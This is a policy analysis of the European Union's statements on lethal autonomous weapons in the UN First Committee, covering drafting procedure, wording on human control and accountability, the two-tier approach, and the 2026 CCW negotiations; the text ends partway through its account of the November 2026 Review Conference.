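# European Union Statements on Autonomous Weapons in the UN First Committee

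## How the European Union speaks in the First Committee

Each October the European Union (EU) delivers a series of statements in the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly. Its statement on conventional weapons now includes a passage on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A common example is a munition that circles over an area and dives on anything that matches its stored target profile. States disagree on the exact definition, mainly on how much human involvement takes a weapon out of the category.

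The First Committee is the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security, and every UN member has a seat in it. It meets in New York for about five weeks in October and November, according to PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that lobbies the delegations there. The *Report of the First Committee* (2025) sets out three phases of work: a general debate, a discussion by theme, and votes on draft resolutions. The EU's conventional weapons statement belongs to the second phase. The full Assembly takes the final vote, usually in December. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations that states don't have to follow, but they can start a process. For example, states held informal consultations on LAWS in New York in May 2025 under resolution 79/62.

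States negotiate on the weapons themselves outside the First Committee, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its parties, which number 128 according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all parties, has discussed LAWS there. At the review conference of November 2026, the parties failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban but agreed to talks aimed at regulating the weapons by 2028 (Reuters, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, 2026).

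International humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to LAWS as it does to any other weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military gain. Many states also accept a duty to review a new weapon before fielding it. Australia called such reviews "a critical guardrail" in October 2023 (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 19th meeting*, 2023). People bear all these duties, even though a machine makes the final selection of targets when LAWS are used.

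### Speaking without a vote

The EU is an observer at the UN. Its rights in the General Assembly and its committees come from *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011), which the Assembly adopted as resolution 65/276 by 180 votes to none with two abstentions. EU representatives may join the speakers' list among the major groups, circulate documents and reply once per agenda item. They may propose amendments orally, but the Assembly votes on these only if a member state asks it to. They may not vote, co-sponsor draft resolutions or nominate candidates. The positions they present must be those of the EU and its member states "as agreed by them".

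Before 2011 the EU could speak only after every UN member had spoken, so the country holding the rotating Presidency of the Council (where member governments sit) spoke for it. Other delegations could not always tell whether that country was speaking for the Union or for itself. Gatti (2021), in *The EEAS in Multilateral Fora*, found that the Presidency's statements on the EU's behalf in the First Committee fell from seven in the 2009 session to three in 2019, while statements by EU representatives rose from none to 13.

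The Presidency keeps a role because only states can make some speeches, chiefly the explanation of vote, in which a state gives its reasons for voting as it did. EU diplomats can partly get around this by making a general statement about a draft resolution without mentioning a vote, as they did in November 2024 on a draft about the Biological Weapons Convention (European Union, *EU General Statement*, 2024). Member states vote individually and often differ. Gatti found 41 split votes among them in the Assembly's 2018 plenary session. At least 16 were on resolutions that had already divided the members between 2009 and 2012, on subjects such as nuclear weapons and colonialism.

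### From Brussels to New York

The EU generally makes foreign policy decisions unanimously. Under Article 31 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), a government that abstains and makes a formal declaration need not apply the decision, but accepts that it binds the Union. The treaty permits majority voting in some foreign policy cases, but not for decisions "having military or defence implications", which very likely include positions on autonomous weapons.

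Article 34 also requires member states to coordinate in international organisations and uphold the Union's positions there. This duty is hard to enforce because the EU's Court of Justice has almost no jurisdiction over this part of the treaty, so a government that departs from those positions answers to the other member states rather than to a court.

The Council of the European Union's *EU Statements in multilateral organisations* (2011) sets out separate rules for speeches. The EU may make a statement only where it has competence and an agreed position, and on sensitive matters the preparation should stay "internal and consensual". If the diplomats in New York cannot settle a problem in applying the rules, it can be referred to Brussels and as high as Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU. Member states may also make their own statements if they respect "sincere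 cooperation", a phrase open to broad interpretation.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, does most of the drafting. Its officials write initiatives for the High Representative (in effect the EU's foreign minister) and chair many of the working parties where national diplomats review the texts. One of those chairs, Eran Nagan, explained in EUNPDC's training course *The disarmament machinery and the European Union* that officials and member states prepare positions in a Brussels working party, and the EU missions in New York, Geneva and Vienna then handle coordination.

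The Council of the European Union's *List of working papers (WK) distributed to the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Subgroup* (2024) lists the drafts of a paper on EU priorities for that autumn's First Committee, along with member states' comments. Eight governments commented in writing between the first draft, circulated on 3 July 2024, and the final version, dated 12 July. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland commented jointly on 5 July, and Latvia also commented on its own. Hungary, Austria and Germany followed. A revised version was circulated on 10 July, and France commented the next day. A similar paper was circulating two years later, when the Austrian Parliament (2026) registered a revised draft of the priorities for the 81st session.

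The priorities paper is only an early stage, and the delegations settle the details in New York. Gatti cites an estimate of about 1,300 coordination meetings a year on the EU's premises there. Someone from the EU delegation usually reads out the agreed statement (72% of EU statements in the Assembly's 2018 and 2019 sessions), but specialists sometimes fly in to do it. According to the heading of the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), the speaker at a UN meeting on small arms in June 2026 was Michał Karczmarz, the External Action Service official who chairs the working party on arms exports.

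### The opening formula and the aligned countries

EU speakers begin by stating on whose behalf they speak, and the wording varies in a way that may seem significant. The conventional weapons statements of 2024 and 2025 open "on behalf of the European Union". The European Union's *EU Statement* (2025) on regional disarmament, delivered four days after the 2025 conventional weapons statement, adds "and its Member States".

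Under the 2011 rules, the choice of formula depends on legal competence. The short formula is for the EU's own actions and responsibilities, including those in foreign and security policy, while the longer one is for positions the EU and its members share. The rules ended a dispute in which, according to Gatti, the United Kingdom blocked a series of EU statements because it wanted the longer formula.

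In practice, the choice of formula does not consistently follow the subject. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2024) on regional disarmament used the short formula, so the wording changed within a year although the subject did not. In October 2025, its *EU Statement* (2025) on nuclear weapons used the short formula and its *EU Statement* (2025) on other disarmament measures used the long one. Its *Arms Trade Treaty* (2026) statement in Geneva, which was about conventional arms, also used the long one. Because usage varies and both kinds of statement need an agreed position, the short formula in the LAWS texts should not be read as a sign that the members disagree or hold the position less firmly.

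After the formula, the statement lists other countries that "align", or formally associate, themselves with it. The list in the 2025 conventional weapons statement had nine countries: seven candidates for EU membership (North Macedonia, Montenegro, Albania, Ukraine, Moldova, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Georgia) plus Iceland and Monaco. Serbia and Türkiye, also candidates, were not on it. The list changes from text to text. Norway and San Marino aligned with the regional statement four days later, and Georgia did not. Countries align with the speech as a whole, so a country's presence on the list is weak evidence of its views on autonomous weapons in particular.

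### The statement of 23 October 2025

The European Union's *EU Statement -- UN General Assembly 1st Committee* (2025) on conventional weapons is about 1,530 words long as published. The version a delegate reads aloud can be shorter. For the regional debate that month, the EU also filed its *Statement on Regional Disarmament and Security* as a text marked "for delivery only", which omits parts of the published version. Speaking time is scarce. According to a United Nations transcript, the committee's chair announced the morning after the EU's conventional weapons statement that 70 speakers were still waiting on the same subject.

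| Subject, in order | Words (approx.) | What the EU calls for or promises |
|---|---|---|
| Opening, Ukraine, Gaza | 230 | Full implementation of the Gaza ceasefire agreement |
| Anti-personnel landmines | 350 | €2.7 million for the mine ban convention's support unit |
| Cluster munitions | 90 | An end to indiscriminate use |
| The CCW and IHL in general | 70 | All states to join the CCW |
| Military AI in general | 40 | Continued international dialogue |
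| LAWS | 210 | Concrete results from the CCW by the end of 2026 |
| Small arms and ammunition | 140 | Action plans running to 2030 |
| Improvised bombs, other mines, explosive weapons in populated areas | 160 | Precautions to protect civilians |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 160 | All states to join; no arms transfers to Russia |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms | 70 | Timely and complete reporting |

LAWS get about a seventh of the statement. Landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and the Arms Trade Treaty together get three and a half times as much. Landmines are the only weapon that gets more words than LAWS, and the paragraph containing the LAWS passage is the longest in the statement. In it, the EU spends roughly a sentence each on human control, accountability, a possible mix of prohibition and regulation, and the choice of forum. It mentions no funding for any of this, while the landmine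 passage includes budget lines, an action plan and a list of contaminated countries.

In the same debate, the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, spoke in a national capacity "in addition to" the EU statement (Kingdom of the Netherlands, *UNGA 1C80*). As chair of the GGE, he also reported that two-thirds of its mandate had elapsed, with two formal sessions left, and invited states outside the CCW to attend as observers. He went somewhat further than the EU text by acknowledging the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" and calling for clear measures, not tied to any one technology, where existing law falls short.

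Unlike the EU, the Netherlands also expressed regret that several European countries were withdrawing from the mine ban convention and the convention on cluster munitions, though it acknowledged the circumstances in which they had decided to do so.

### Reading what the EU leaves out

EU statements require consensus, so they should contain only what all 27 members can accept, and an omission may mark a point on which they could not agree. This is an inference, since the EU does not publish its members' objections. The British blockade of 2011 supports it, because it showed that one government could hold up statements over just an opening phrase.

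Landmines allow a better test because the disagreement among EU members is public, and the omissions in the EU's statement are what one would predict from that split. By the autumn of 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland had all given notice that they were leaving the mine ban convention, and Lithuania had already left the one on cluster munitions. The EU's statement praised the mine ban at length and did not mention the departures. It urged all states to join the CCW and the Arms Trade Treaty, to which every EU member belongs. It made no such appeal for the mine or cluster munitions conventions, and on cluster munitions it pledged itself only to the treaty's "humanitarian objectives".

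A delegation may also omit a subject because the EU statement already covers it. In October 2023 Romania's delegate fully aligned with the EU statement and then spoke only about the Arms Trade Treaty, because Romania was about to preside over the treaty's next conference and was introducing a draft resolution on it. Its silence on LAWS is not evidence that it doubted the EU's position. An omission from the EU statement itself may mean more, because that statement does not rely on a fuller text.

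The public record also does not show how the sentences on LAWS were drafted. The Council's 2024 list gives the titles of the national comments but not their content. The responsible Brussels subgroup met nine days before the 2025 statement. Its agenda, the Council of the European Union's *Meeting of the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament subgroup (CONOP)* (2025), has items on landmines and arms tracing but none on LAWS or the First Committee. The delegations may have settled the passage on LAWS in New York or carried most of it over from earlier texts.

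The most conspicuous omission in that passage is a call for a legally binding instrument. The EU welcomes the GGE's progress on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". The drafters may simply have copied this phrase from the GGE's mandate, but national speeches make disagreement among member states the likelier explanation. In the 2023 debate, Spain said it fully subscribed to the EU statement, and a few minutes later its delegate named "negotiating a legally binding instrument" as the ultimate goal.

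## What the statements say about law, responsibility and human control

The EU's first passage on LAWS had three sentences about meetings and no position on the weapons themselves. Eleven years later, the passage covered law, accountability, human control and ethics, and referred to a plan to ban some of the weapons and regulate the rest.

### The passage from 2014 to 2025

The earliest known EU passage on autonomous weapons dates from 2014, but the EU may have raised the subject in 2013. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from First Committee 2013* (2013), an index of speeches kept by a disarmament monitoring group, lists an EU speech on 28 October 2013, apparently in the conventional weapons debate. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, collected that month's statements on autonomous weapons in *More states speak out at UN* (2013), which quotes 16 countries but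 not the EU and warns that some statements were not online. Greece, one of the 16, said on 29 October that the CCW was well placed to gather "diplomatic, legal and military expertise" on the issue. The EU used the same words a year later. Greece may have taken them from the EU's speech the day before, though the EU could have praised the CCW in that speech without mentioning autonomous weapons.

The campaign's *Back to the United Nations in New York* (2014) quotes a passage from the EU's statement of 21 October 2014, which followed the first informal expert meeting on LAWS in Geneva that May. The EU welcomed the discussions, said they had helped build a common understanding, and looked forward to the next meeting. The campaign's *Concern & support at First Committee* (2015) shortens the EU's text of 26 October 2015, which was much the same.

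Neither EU extract discusses human control, but some member states were already doing so. Sweden said in 2014 that humans should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines, and the Netherlands wanted to clarify what "meaningful human control" meant. In 2015 Germany spoke of "a common understanding" that machines should not take such decisions without human intervention.

The later texts come from a United Nations transcript, *First Committee 18th meeting* (2023), and from the statements the European Union published in 2024 and 2025.

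| Year | Wording on law | Wording on human control | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | The CCW is "an essential part" of IHL | None | First known passage on LAWS |
| 2015 | As in 2014 | None in the extract | Little |
| 2023 | "necessity of compliance with international law, in particular" IHL | Human beings "must exert control" | Accountability, ethics, support for the two-tier approach |
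| 2024 | Control and accountability serve "to ensure compliance" | "appropriate levels of human control must be retained" | An adjective for control; a promise to promote the two-tier approach in the GGE; no mention of ethics in relation to LAWS |
| 2025 | As in 2024 | "context-appropriate human judgment and control must be retained" | "Judgment"; elements of an instrument; "possible prohibition and regulation"; ethics again |

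The table has no rows for 2016 to 2022, but the EU may have addressed the subject in those years, and some of the wording listed as new in 2023 may be older. In 2019, for example, the CCW parties endorsed 11 guiding principles on LAWS, including that IHL continues to apply fully to such weapons and that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The EU's later sentences on law and accountability closely follow these principles.

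In 2023, the EU's speaker, Michał Karczmarz, told the committee that he was delivering an abridged statement and that the full version would go to its secretariat. An adjective missing from the 2023 row may therefore appear in the full version. The comparison ends in October 2025 because no EU statement on conventional weapons from the October 2026 session has been found.

### What the claims commit states to

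In its statements from 2023 to 2025, the EU assumes, without explicitly saying so, that IHL applies fully to LAWS, and calls for compliance. This call adds little to states' existing obligations.

The EU's sentence also leaves open whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law, so both Mexico and the Netherlands could accept it. In the 2015 debate, Mexico argued that these weapons could not ensure distinction, proportionality or precaution, and so would already be illegal. The Netherlands started from the same body of law but concluded only that states should comply with it as they developed new systems.

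The EU's usual phrase is "international law, in particular" IHL. The reference to international law as a whole matters because IHL applies only in armed conflict. Human rights law would govern police use of an autonomous weapon against rioters, but the New York passages on LAWS do not mention it explicitly. The EU did mention human rights law, along with the UN Charter, in a Geneva statement on military AI in general to the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body separate from the CCW. That statement is undated but was online by August 2026.

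The EU states that human beings "remain accountable for decisions over the use of force". A government that accepts this cannot blame the software when a weapon destroys an ambulance. But the EU's wording does not identify which person is accountable. Engineers train a munition's recognition software, officials approve the weapon, a commander chooses where to use it and an operator launches it. Each of them might act reasonably on what they know, and the munition might still hit the ambulance. Convicting any of them of a war crime would then be difficult, because war crimes generally require a guilty state of mind. The state might still owe reparations, but the EU's sentence covers only the accountability of human beings.

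Pakistan warned in 2014 that LAWS would create an "accountability vacuum" for this reason. Negotiators in Geneva have since tried to be more specific. In *Box V*, a March 2026 statement to the GGE, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a line in the group's draft stating that responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The same draft referred to a "chain of human command and control", which at least indicates where to look for the responsible person. The EU's New York texts have no equivalent.

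Human control is even harder to define, because a weapon whose operator must approve every target is arguably not a LAWS. "Control over LAWS" must therefore mean something else, and there are at least two possibilities. A commander could set the type of target, the area and the time limit beforehand, or an operator could watch the weapon in flight and call off an attack. The second option requires a working radio link, which an enemy may jam, and enough time for a person to react. The EU has not said in New York whether the first would be enough by itself.

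The adjectives used to describe human control imply a minimum level of human involvement without specifying it. In 2015 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop IHL, urged states to consider what "meaningful, or appropriate or effective" control would be. Costa Rica wanted a definition of "significant" control, and Israel wanted one of "meaningful" control.

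In 2024 and 2025 the EU said that humans must keep control and remain accountable "in order to ensure compliance" with international law. On this reasoning, control is a means to lawful conduct. If a machine someday distinguished soldiers from civilians more reliably than people do, the argument for keeping a person involved would be much weaker. Sweden's 2014 objection would still apply, because Sweden objected to delegating the decision at all, however well the machine performed.

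The EU's references to ethics could make room for that objection. In 2023 it wanted the outcome of the Geneva talks to take into account "the relevant ethical considerations", and it used almost the same phrase in 2025. A government could take ethics into account and still deploy the weapon. The EU does not list the considerations or say what should happen when a lawful weapon seems morally unacceptable. The Martens clause, a long-standing provision of IHL, partly connects law and ethics by protecting people under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause alone can make a weapon illegal.

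In 2024 the EU mentioned ethics only in its separate sentence on military AI. In 2025 it mentioned ethics in the LAWS passage again, so the 2024 omission probably did not reflect a settled decision to treat the weapons as a purely legal matter. The wording of these statements can change without a change of policy, so the other differences between 2024 and 2025 may not reflect policy changes either.

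### The two-tier approach

The two-tier approach in the EU's statements came from a group of its member states. France and Germany submitted an outline to the GGE in 2021. In July 2022 Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden, together with Norway, submitted a joint working paper proposing that states outlaw systems operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous features. By October 2023 at the latest, the whole EU supported "the so-called two-tier approach".

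Versions of the plan differ mainly over what to prohibit. The seven governments would prohibit weapons that lack human control. The GGE's 2023 report instead based its prohibition on compliance with IHL, so states must not use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply. In 2021, the ICRC had recommended a wider ban that would cover weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any autonomous weapon designed or used to attack people.

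There is more agreement about regulation. The usual measures are limits on the types of target and on where, for how long and at what scale a weapon operates, as well as training, testing and some means of human intervention.

For example, a munition that attacks air-defence radars circles over an area until it detects a military radar signal, then dives on the source. Under the legal test, it would be regulated rather than prohibited because it could be used lawfully, for instance over a desert where the only transmitters belong to the enemy's army. Its users might have to restrict it to signals they had tested, confine it to an area they had recently surveyed, and limit the flight to an hour or two so that vehicles or people would not have time to move in. Sending the same munition over a city for nine hours would break the rules, although the weapon itself would still be legal.

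If the manufacturer adds software that lets the munition change what counts as a target during flight, the commander can no longer foresee what it will attack, and the case for prohibition becomes strong. A munition with fixed software that targets people carrying rifles may be unable to recognise that someone is surrendering, or is a farmer guarding livestock. The ICRC would ban it, but a government applying the legal test might reply that it could use the weapon lawfully in a fenced border strip that no civilian enters. The EU's New York statements do not settle this second case, although it is probably the one that matters most to the public.

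Critics object that a ban on weapons that cannot comply with IHL would prohibit nothing new, since using them is already illegal. This is logically correct. The usual reply is that someone has to apply the general rule, and at present each government applies it to its own weapons, often in secret. A ban would give other states a specific rule to cite.

Blinding lasers are the obvious precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons. IHL already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but governments disagreed about whether that rule covered deliberate blinding. A 1995 CCW protocol settled the question for the states that joined it. In 2013, Stop Killer Robots cited the protocol as a ban adopted before anyone had used the weapon. A treaty could also prohibit development and transfer, whereas much of IHL concerns use.

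The strength of this reply depends on how the rule is drafted. The laser protocol describes a particular kind of weapon. If a rule on LAWS instead prohibited only "systems that cannot comply with IHL", each government would still judge its own systems, and the objection would stand. A ban on weapons that change their targets without human approval would be much harder to evade through interpretation. The seven governments' test avoids the objection, but few armies want a weapon completely outside their control, so the ban might cover nothing that anyone intends to build. Under either version, most of the new obligations would come from the regulations.

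### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The EU made only a small change to its sentence on human control in 2025. Its 2024 wording was close to the US Department of Defense's requirement, in place since 2012, for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but with "control" in place of "judgment". In 2025 the EU asked for both. Judgment is a person's decision about, for example, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, while control is the ability to make the weapon act on that decision. Someone can exercise judgment once, at launch, and have no control afterwards, so the 2025 sentence, read literally, is slightly more demanding. "Context-appropriate" adds little, because what is appropriate always depends on the circumstances, though it does make it easier for a government to argue that its own circumstances call for less.

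The EU probably took the new wording from Geneva, where the GGE's chair maintained a working draft known as the rolling text. In 2025 that draft used the expression "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The draft was meant to find language that all the parties could accept, including those that preferred "judgment". Using the same expression kept the EU's New York statement in line with the negotiations. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that the chair was still presenting changes to the draft in January 2026.

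The EU's 2025 statement welcomed elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which does not commit it to a treaty. This is still a small advance on its 2024 statement, which did not mention an instrument of any kind. However, the 2025 statement did not mention negotiations, and it is weaker than the resolution that the First Committee adopted two weeks later by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), that resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

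The EU committed itself to less on the two-tier approach in 2025 than in 2024. In 2024 it said that it "supports" the approach and would promote it in the GGE. In 2025 it said that the approach "offers a path" to the weapons' "possible prohibition and regulation". It no longer promised to promote the approach, and "possible" leaves open whether states will prohibit or regulate anything. However, the 2025 statement is the only one of the three recent texts in which the EU explains what the two tiers are for.

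The edit has at least two plausible explanations. By 2025 the chair's draft already combined prohibitions with regulations, so the EU had less need to campaign for the idea and some reason to sound flexible while others were still deciding. Or one or more member states may have become reluctant to endorse a ban in advance. The departures from the mine ban convention show that attitudes to weapons bans were shifting in part of the Union, but they don't show that any of the departing governments asked for this edit, and the EU gave no reason for it in the statement. The public commitment is weaker, but it is too early to say whether the policy has also weakened.

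In a smaller edit, the EU added a reference to existing law. In 2024 it wanted a common understanding of the "legal and ethical implications" of military AI, which it changed in 2025 to "the existing legal obligations and ethical implications". The word "existing" would be welcome to governments that see no need for new rules, since they often stress that current law is enough. Those that want a treaty can accept it too, because they also think current law applies.

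In its undated Geneva statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the EU again paired "human judgment and human control", this time without an adjective, and said that people must maintain them "at all times". This wording is firmer than "context-appropriate". But the statement was about military AI in general and control over the use of force, so the EU had not necessarily dropped the qualifier for LAWS.

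## Why the EU backs the Geneva convention as the forum

In its 2024 and 2025 statements to the First Committee, the EU called the CCW "the relevant international forum" for LAWS, a phrase it had already used in Geneva in November 2018. The phrase identifies where states should work without specifying what they should produce, which probably makes it easier for 27 governments to agree on.

### The reasons for Geneva

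The EU explains its choice more fully in Geneva than in New York. In *CCW Conference 2024* (European Union, 2024), a speech to the convention's parties, it called the CCW "a unique international forum gathering diplomatic, legal and military expertise" and cited two earlier successes, the protocols on incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It repeated the argument almost word for word in a working paper submitted with eight non-member countries (European Union, 2025).

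The legal reason is that the CCW applies the general IHL rules against unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects to particular weapons. It is a framework convention with five protocols, and states could add a sixth on LAWS without renegotiating the rest. The convention also already has parties and a calendar of meetings.

The expertise gathered in Geneva is a good reason to build on the work done there, because rules on LAWS depend on details that diplomats cannot settle alone. In *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing he gave in New York in May 2025 as chair of the GGE, Robert in den Bosch asked whether an operator who takes a device out of its box has intervened. He thought probably not, but said the group still had to decide where to draw the line. Expertise is a weak reason to think that no other forum could do this work, since governments can send lawyers, officers and engineers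 to any conference.

The participation of the major military powers is harder to reproduce in another forum. In den Bosch stressed that the CCW's parties include all of them, unlike those of some other weapons treaties. The United States, Russia, China and India have never joined the mine ban convention. A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stays outside can go on making and selling loitering munitions. The EU did not mention these powers in its 2024 passage on LAWS, but in 2025 it called their constructive engagement "essential".

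### The consensus objection

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so one state can block any result. In *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, Magnus Løvold (2026) cites Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has shifted "from an aspiration to a requirement". Løvold, who writes a newsletter published by Lex International, favours a treaty.

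The EU's own complaints support the objection. In both 2024 and 2025, it told the CCW's parties that Russian opposition had removed the protocol on incendiary weapons from their agenda, and it asked them to restore the item. The protocol is one of two that the EU cites as evidence that the forum works. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the parties' annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, which is probably why the EU gave its views that year in a working paper.

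In November 2026, Russia used its veto to try to restrict the EU's right to speak at CCW meetings. The EU has attended these meetings as an observer since 1995, and in recent years has often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Russia demanded that observers speak only in one segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and that the whole segment stop if any party reported a breach. Ireland, speaking as Council president, called this "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Løvold reported that two annual meetings on existing protocols ended without adopting their agendas. The dispute then disrupted the opening of the review conference on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). In the General Assembly, by contrast, resolution 65/276 guarantees the EU a place on the speakers'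 list.

Russia nevertheless prefers the same forum as the EU. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a September 2026 preparatory meeting, Russia's delegate called the CCW the best platform for the subject, warned against moving the discussion elsewhere and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions. The veto is an advantage for a government with that view. But Brazil and South Africa also backed the CCW at that meeting, and both wanted a mandate to negotiate, so a government's choice of forum is poor evidence of whether it wants a treaty.

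States have got around consensus requirements before. They negotiated the mine ban and cluster munitions conventions outside the CCW. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and the General Assembly adopted it by vote a few days later. The EU praises that treaty and the mine ban convention in the same statements where it insists on the CCW as the forum for LAWS.

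A major power that stays out of a treaty at the start may join later, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty in 2020, seven years after abstaining in the vote on it. But Russia never joined the mine ban, and the EU holds Russia responsible for making Ukraine the most mine-contaminated country in the world.

In New York, the EU has urged the major powers to engage but has not directly answered the consensus objection. In den Bosch came closer to answering it in his May 2025 briefing, though he spoke for the GGE and not for the EU. He preferred a slower agreement "with everybody on board" to a "relatively quick fix" that few of the militarily significant states supported. This argument is persuasive only if those states eventually accept rules that change what they build or how they use it. If they use their veto to remove such rules, they will be taking part in the CCW without being restrained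 by it.

The CCW may also suit the EU because the search for consensus in Geneva lets member governments postpone a choice. If a treaty process began elsewhere, each would soon have to decide whether to take part. No EU statement gives this reason, but it fits its members' need to agree on every sentence.

### A second track in New York

The General Assembly has adopted a resolution on LAWS every year since 2023. In the first, 78/241, it asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them. In the second, 79/62, it called for informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members. These took place on 12 and 13 May 2025.

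The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), the draft that became resolution 80/57, has four operative paragraphs. The first calls for a comprehensive approach and encourages states to hold further exchanges. The second stresses the urgency of addressing the weapons within the CCW's purposes and of bringing more states into the convention. The third calls on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". The fourth puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly session that begins in autumn 2026.

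| Resolution | Main request | What the EU said in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General | In 2024, "takes note" of the report, welcomes the many contributions and looks forward to further discussion |
| 79/62 (2024) | Open informal consultations in New York | In 2025, "further notes" that they took place |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the GGE's elements, "with a view to future negotiations" | No mention in its 2025 conventional weapons statement, delivered nine days after the sponsors tabled the draft |

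In UN usage, "takes note" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. By contrast, the EU's 2025 statement "especially welcomes" the GGE's work in Geneva. Three weeks after its 2024 speech in New York, however, the EU told the CCW's parties that the report was relevant "to help the GGE to fulfil its mandate". It thus treated the New York track as a source of material for Geneva.

The EU's part in the May consultations fits this reading. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists the EU as a speaker twice on the first day, after in den Bosch's briefing on the GGE and after the introduction of the Secretary-General's report. It does not list the EU in the sessions on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology or ethics, although Austria and Ireland spoke in nearly all of them. The EU may have wanted to save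 substantive discussion for Geneva, or its members may have preferred to speak for themselves. The list of speakers does not show which explanation is right, and no text of either EU speech has surfaced.

The General Assembly in New York has two advantages over the GGE. It includes every UN member, while about a third of them are outside the CCW and can attend the GGE only as observers, without a say in its decisions. It can also consider matters beyond the conduct of war, and its 2025 resolution refers to human rights law, an arms race, and the risk that armed groups will acquire the weapons. In den Bosch acknowledged that meetings outside the GGE could take up subjects that the group's narrow mandate leaves out.

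The two tracks had largely converged by late 2025, because in resolution 80/57 the Assembly referred the work back to the CCW's parties instead of starting its own negotiation. The main remaining difference was that only the Assembly named future negotiations as the goal.

### What the EU expected, and by when

In 2018 the European Union asked only for the GGE to continue its work the following year, with all options open, including regulation. In October 2024 it told the First Committee that it expected the CCW "to deliver results". A year later it wanted "concrete results by the end of 2026", citing the technology's rapid development.

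The EU sounds more impatient here, but the deadline comes from the GGE's 2023 mandate, under which the group had to report to the review conference at the end of 2026 and, if possible, finish before the end of 2025. In November 2024 the EU still hoped for the earlier date. By October 2025 the GGE was not going to meet it, so the EU named the later one. The EU did not define "concrete results" or say what it would do if there were none.

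### The text of September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report's elements were not binding. The group recommended that the review conference endorse them and decide, again by consensus, how the work should continue.

In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report contained:

- a description of what counts as LAWS;
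- a statement that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of human judgment and control, with an explanation of how people exercise them;
- measures to reduce risk from development through to use;
- provisions on responsibility and accountability.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, described LAWS as weapons combined with technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. This description was an achievement in itself, because states had argued about the definition for a decade. But the draft opened with the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a party could reopen any paragraph at the last session.

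Austria's delegate told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Brazil's delegate said the group had weakened the prohibitions and removed references to reliability, predictability and traceability that every earlier version contained. Traceability would matter if, for example, a munition hit an ambulance. Without records of what the system detected and how its commander had set it, investigators might never learn whether the software or the settings were at fault. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that Belgium had warned earlier in 2026 against deleting paragraphs in a "consensus spree".

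The text matched the EU's 2025 statement fairly well, covering human judgment and control, and accountability. The French and Spanish delegates said it preserved the two-tier approach, but Cuba's delegate thought that approach had been lost. The text matched the statement less well on ethics, since delegates from Panama and Cuba regretted that the ethical considerations were gone.

More than 70 states regarded the elements as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

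### The Review Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the main proposal on LAWS was a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported early in the week. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which usually mark text that delegations have not agreed on.

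On Friday night the supporters made a series of concessions on wording. Instead of a "protocol", they first accepted an instrument that would mix binding and non-binding provisions but was presumed to be a protocol, and then they dropped that presumption. At about two in the morning the draft mandate was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and deleted "prohibitions and restrictions".

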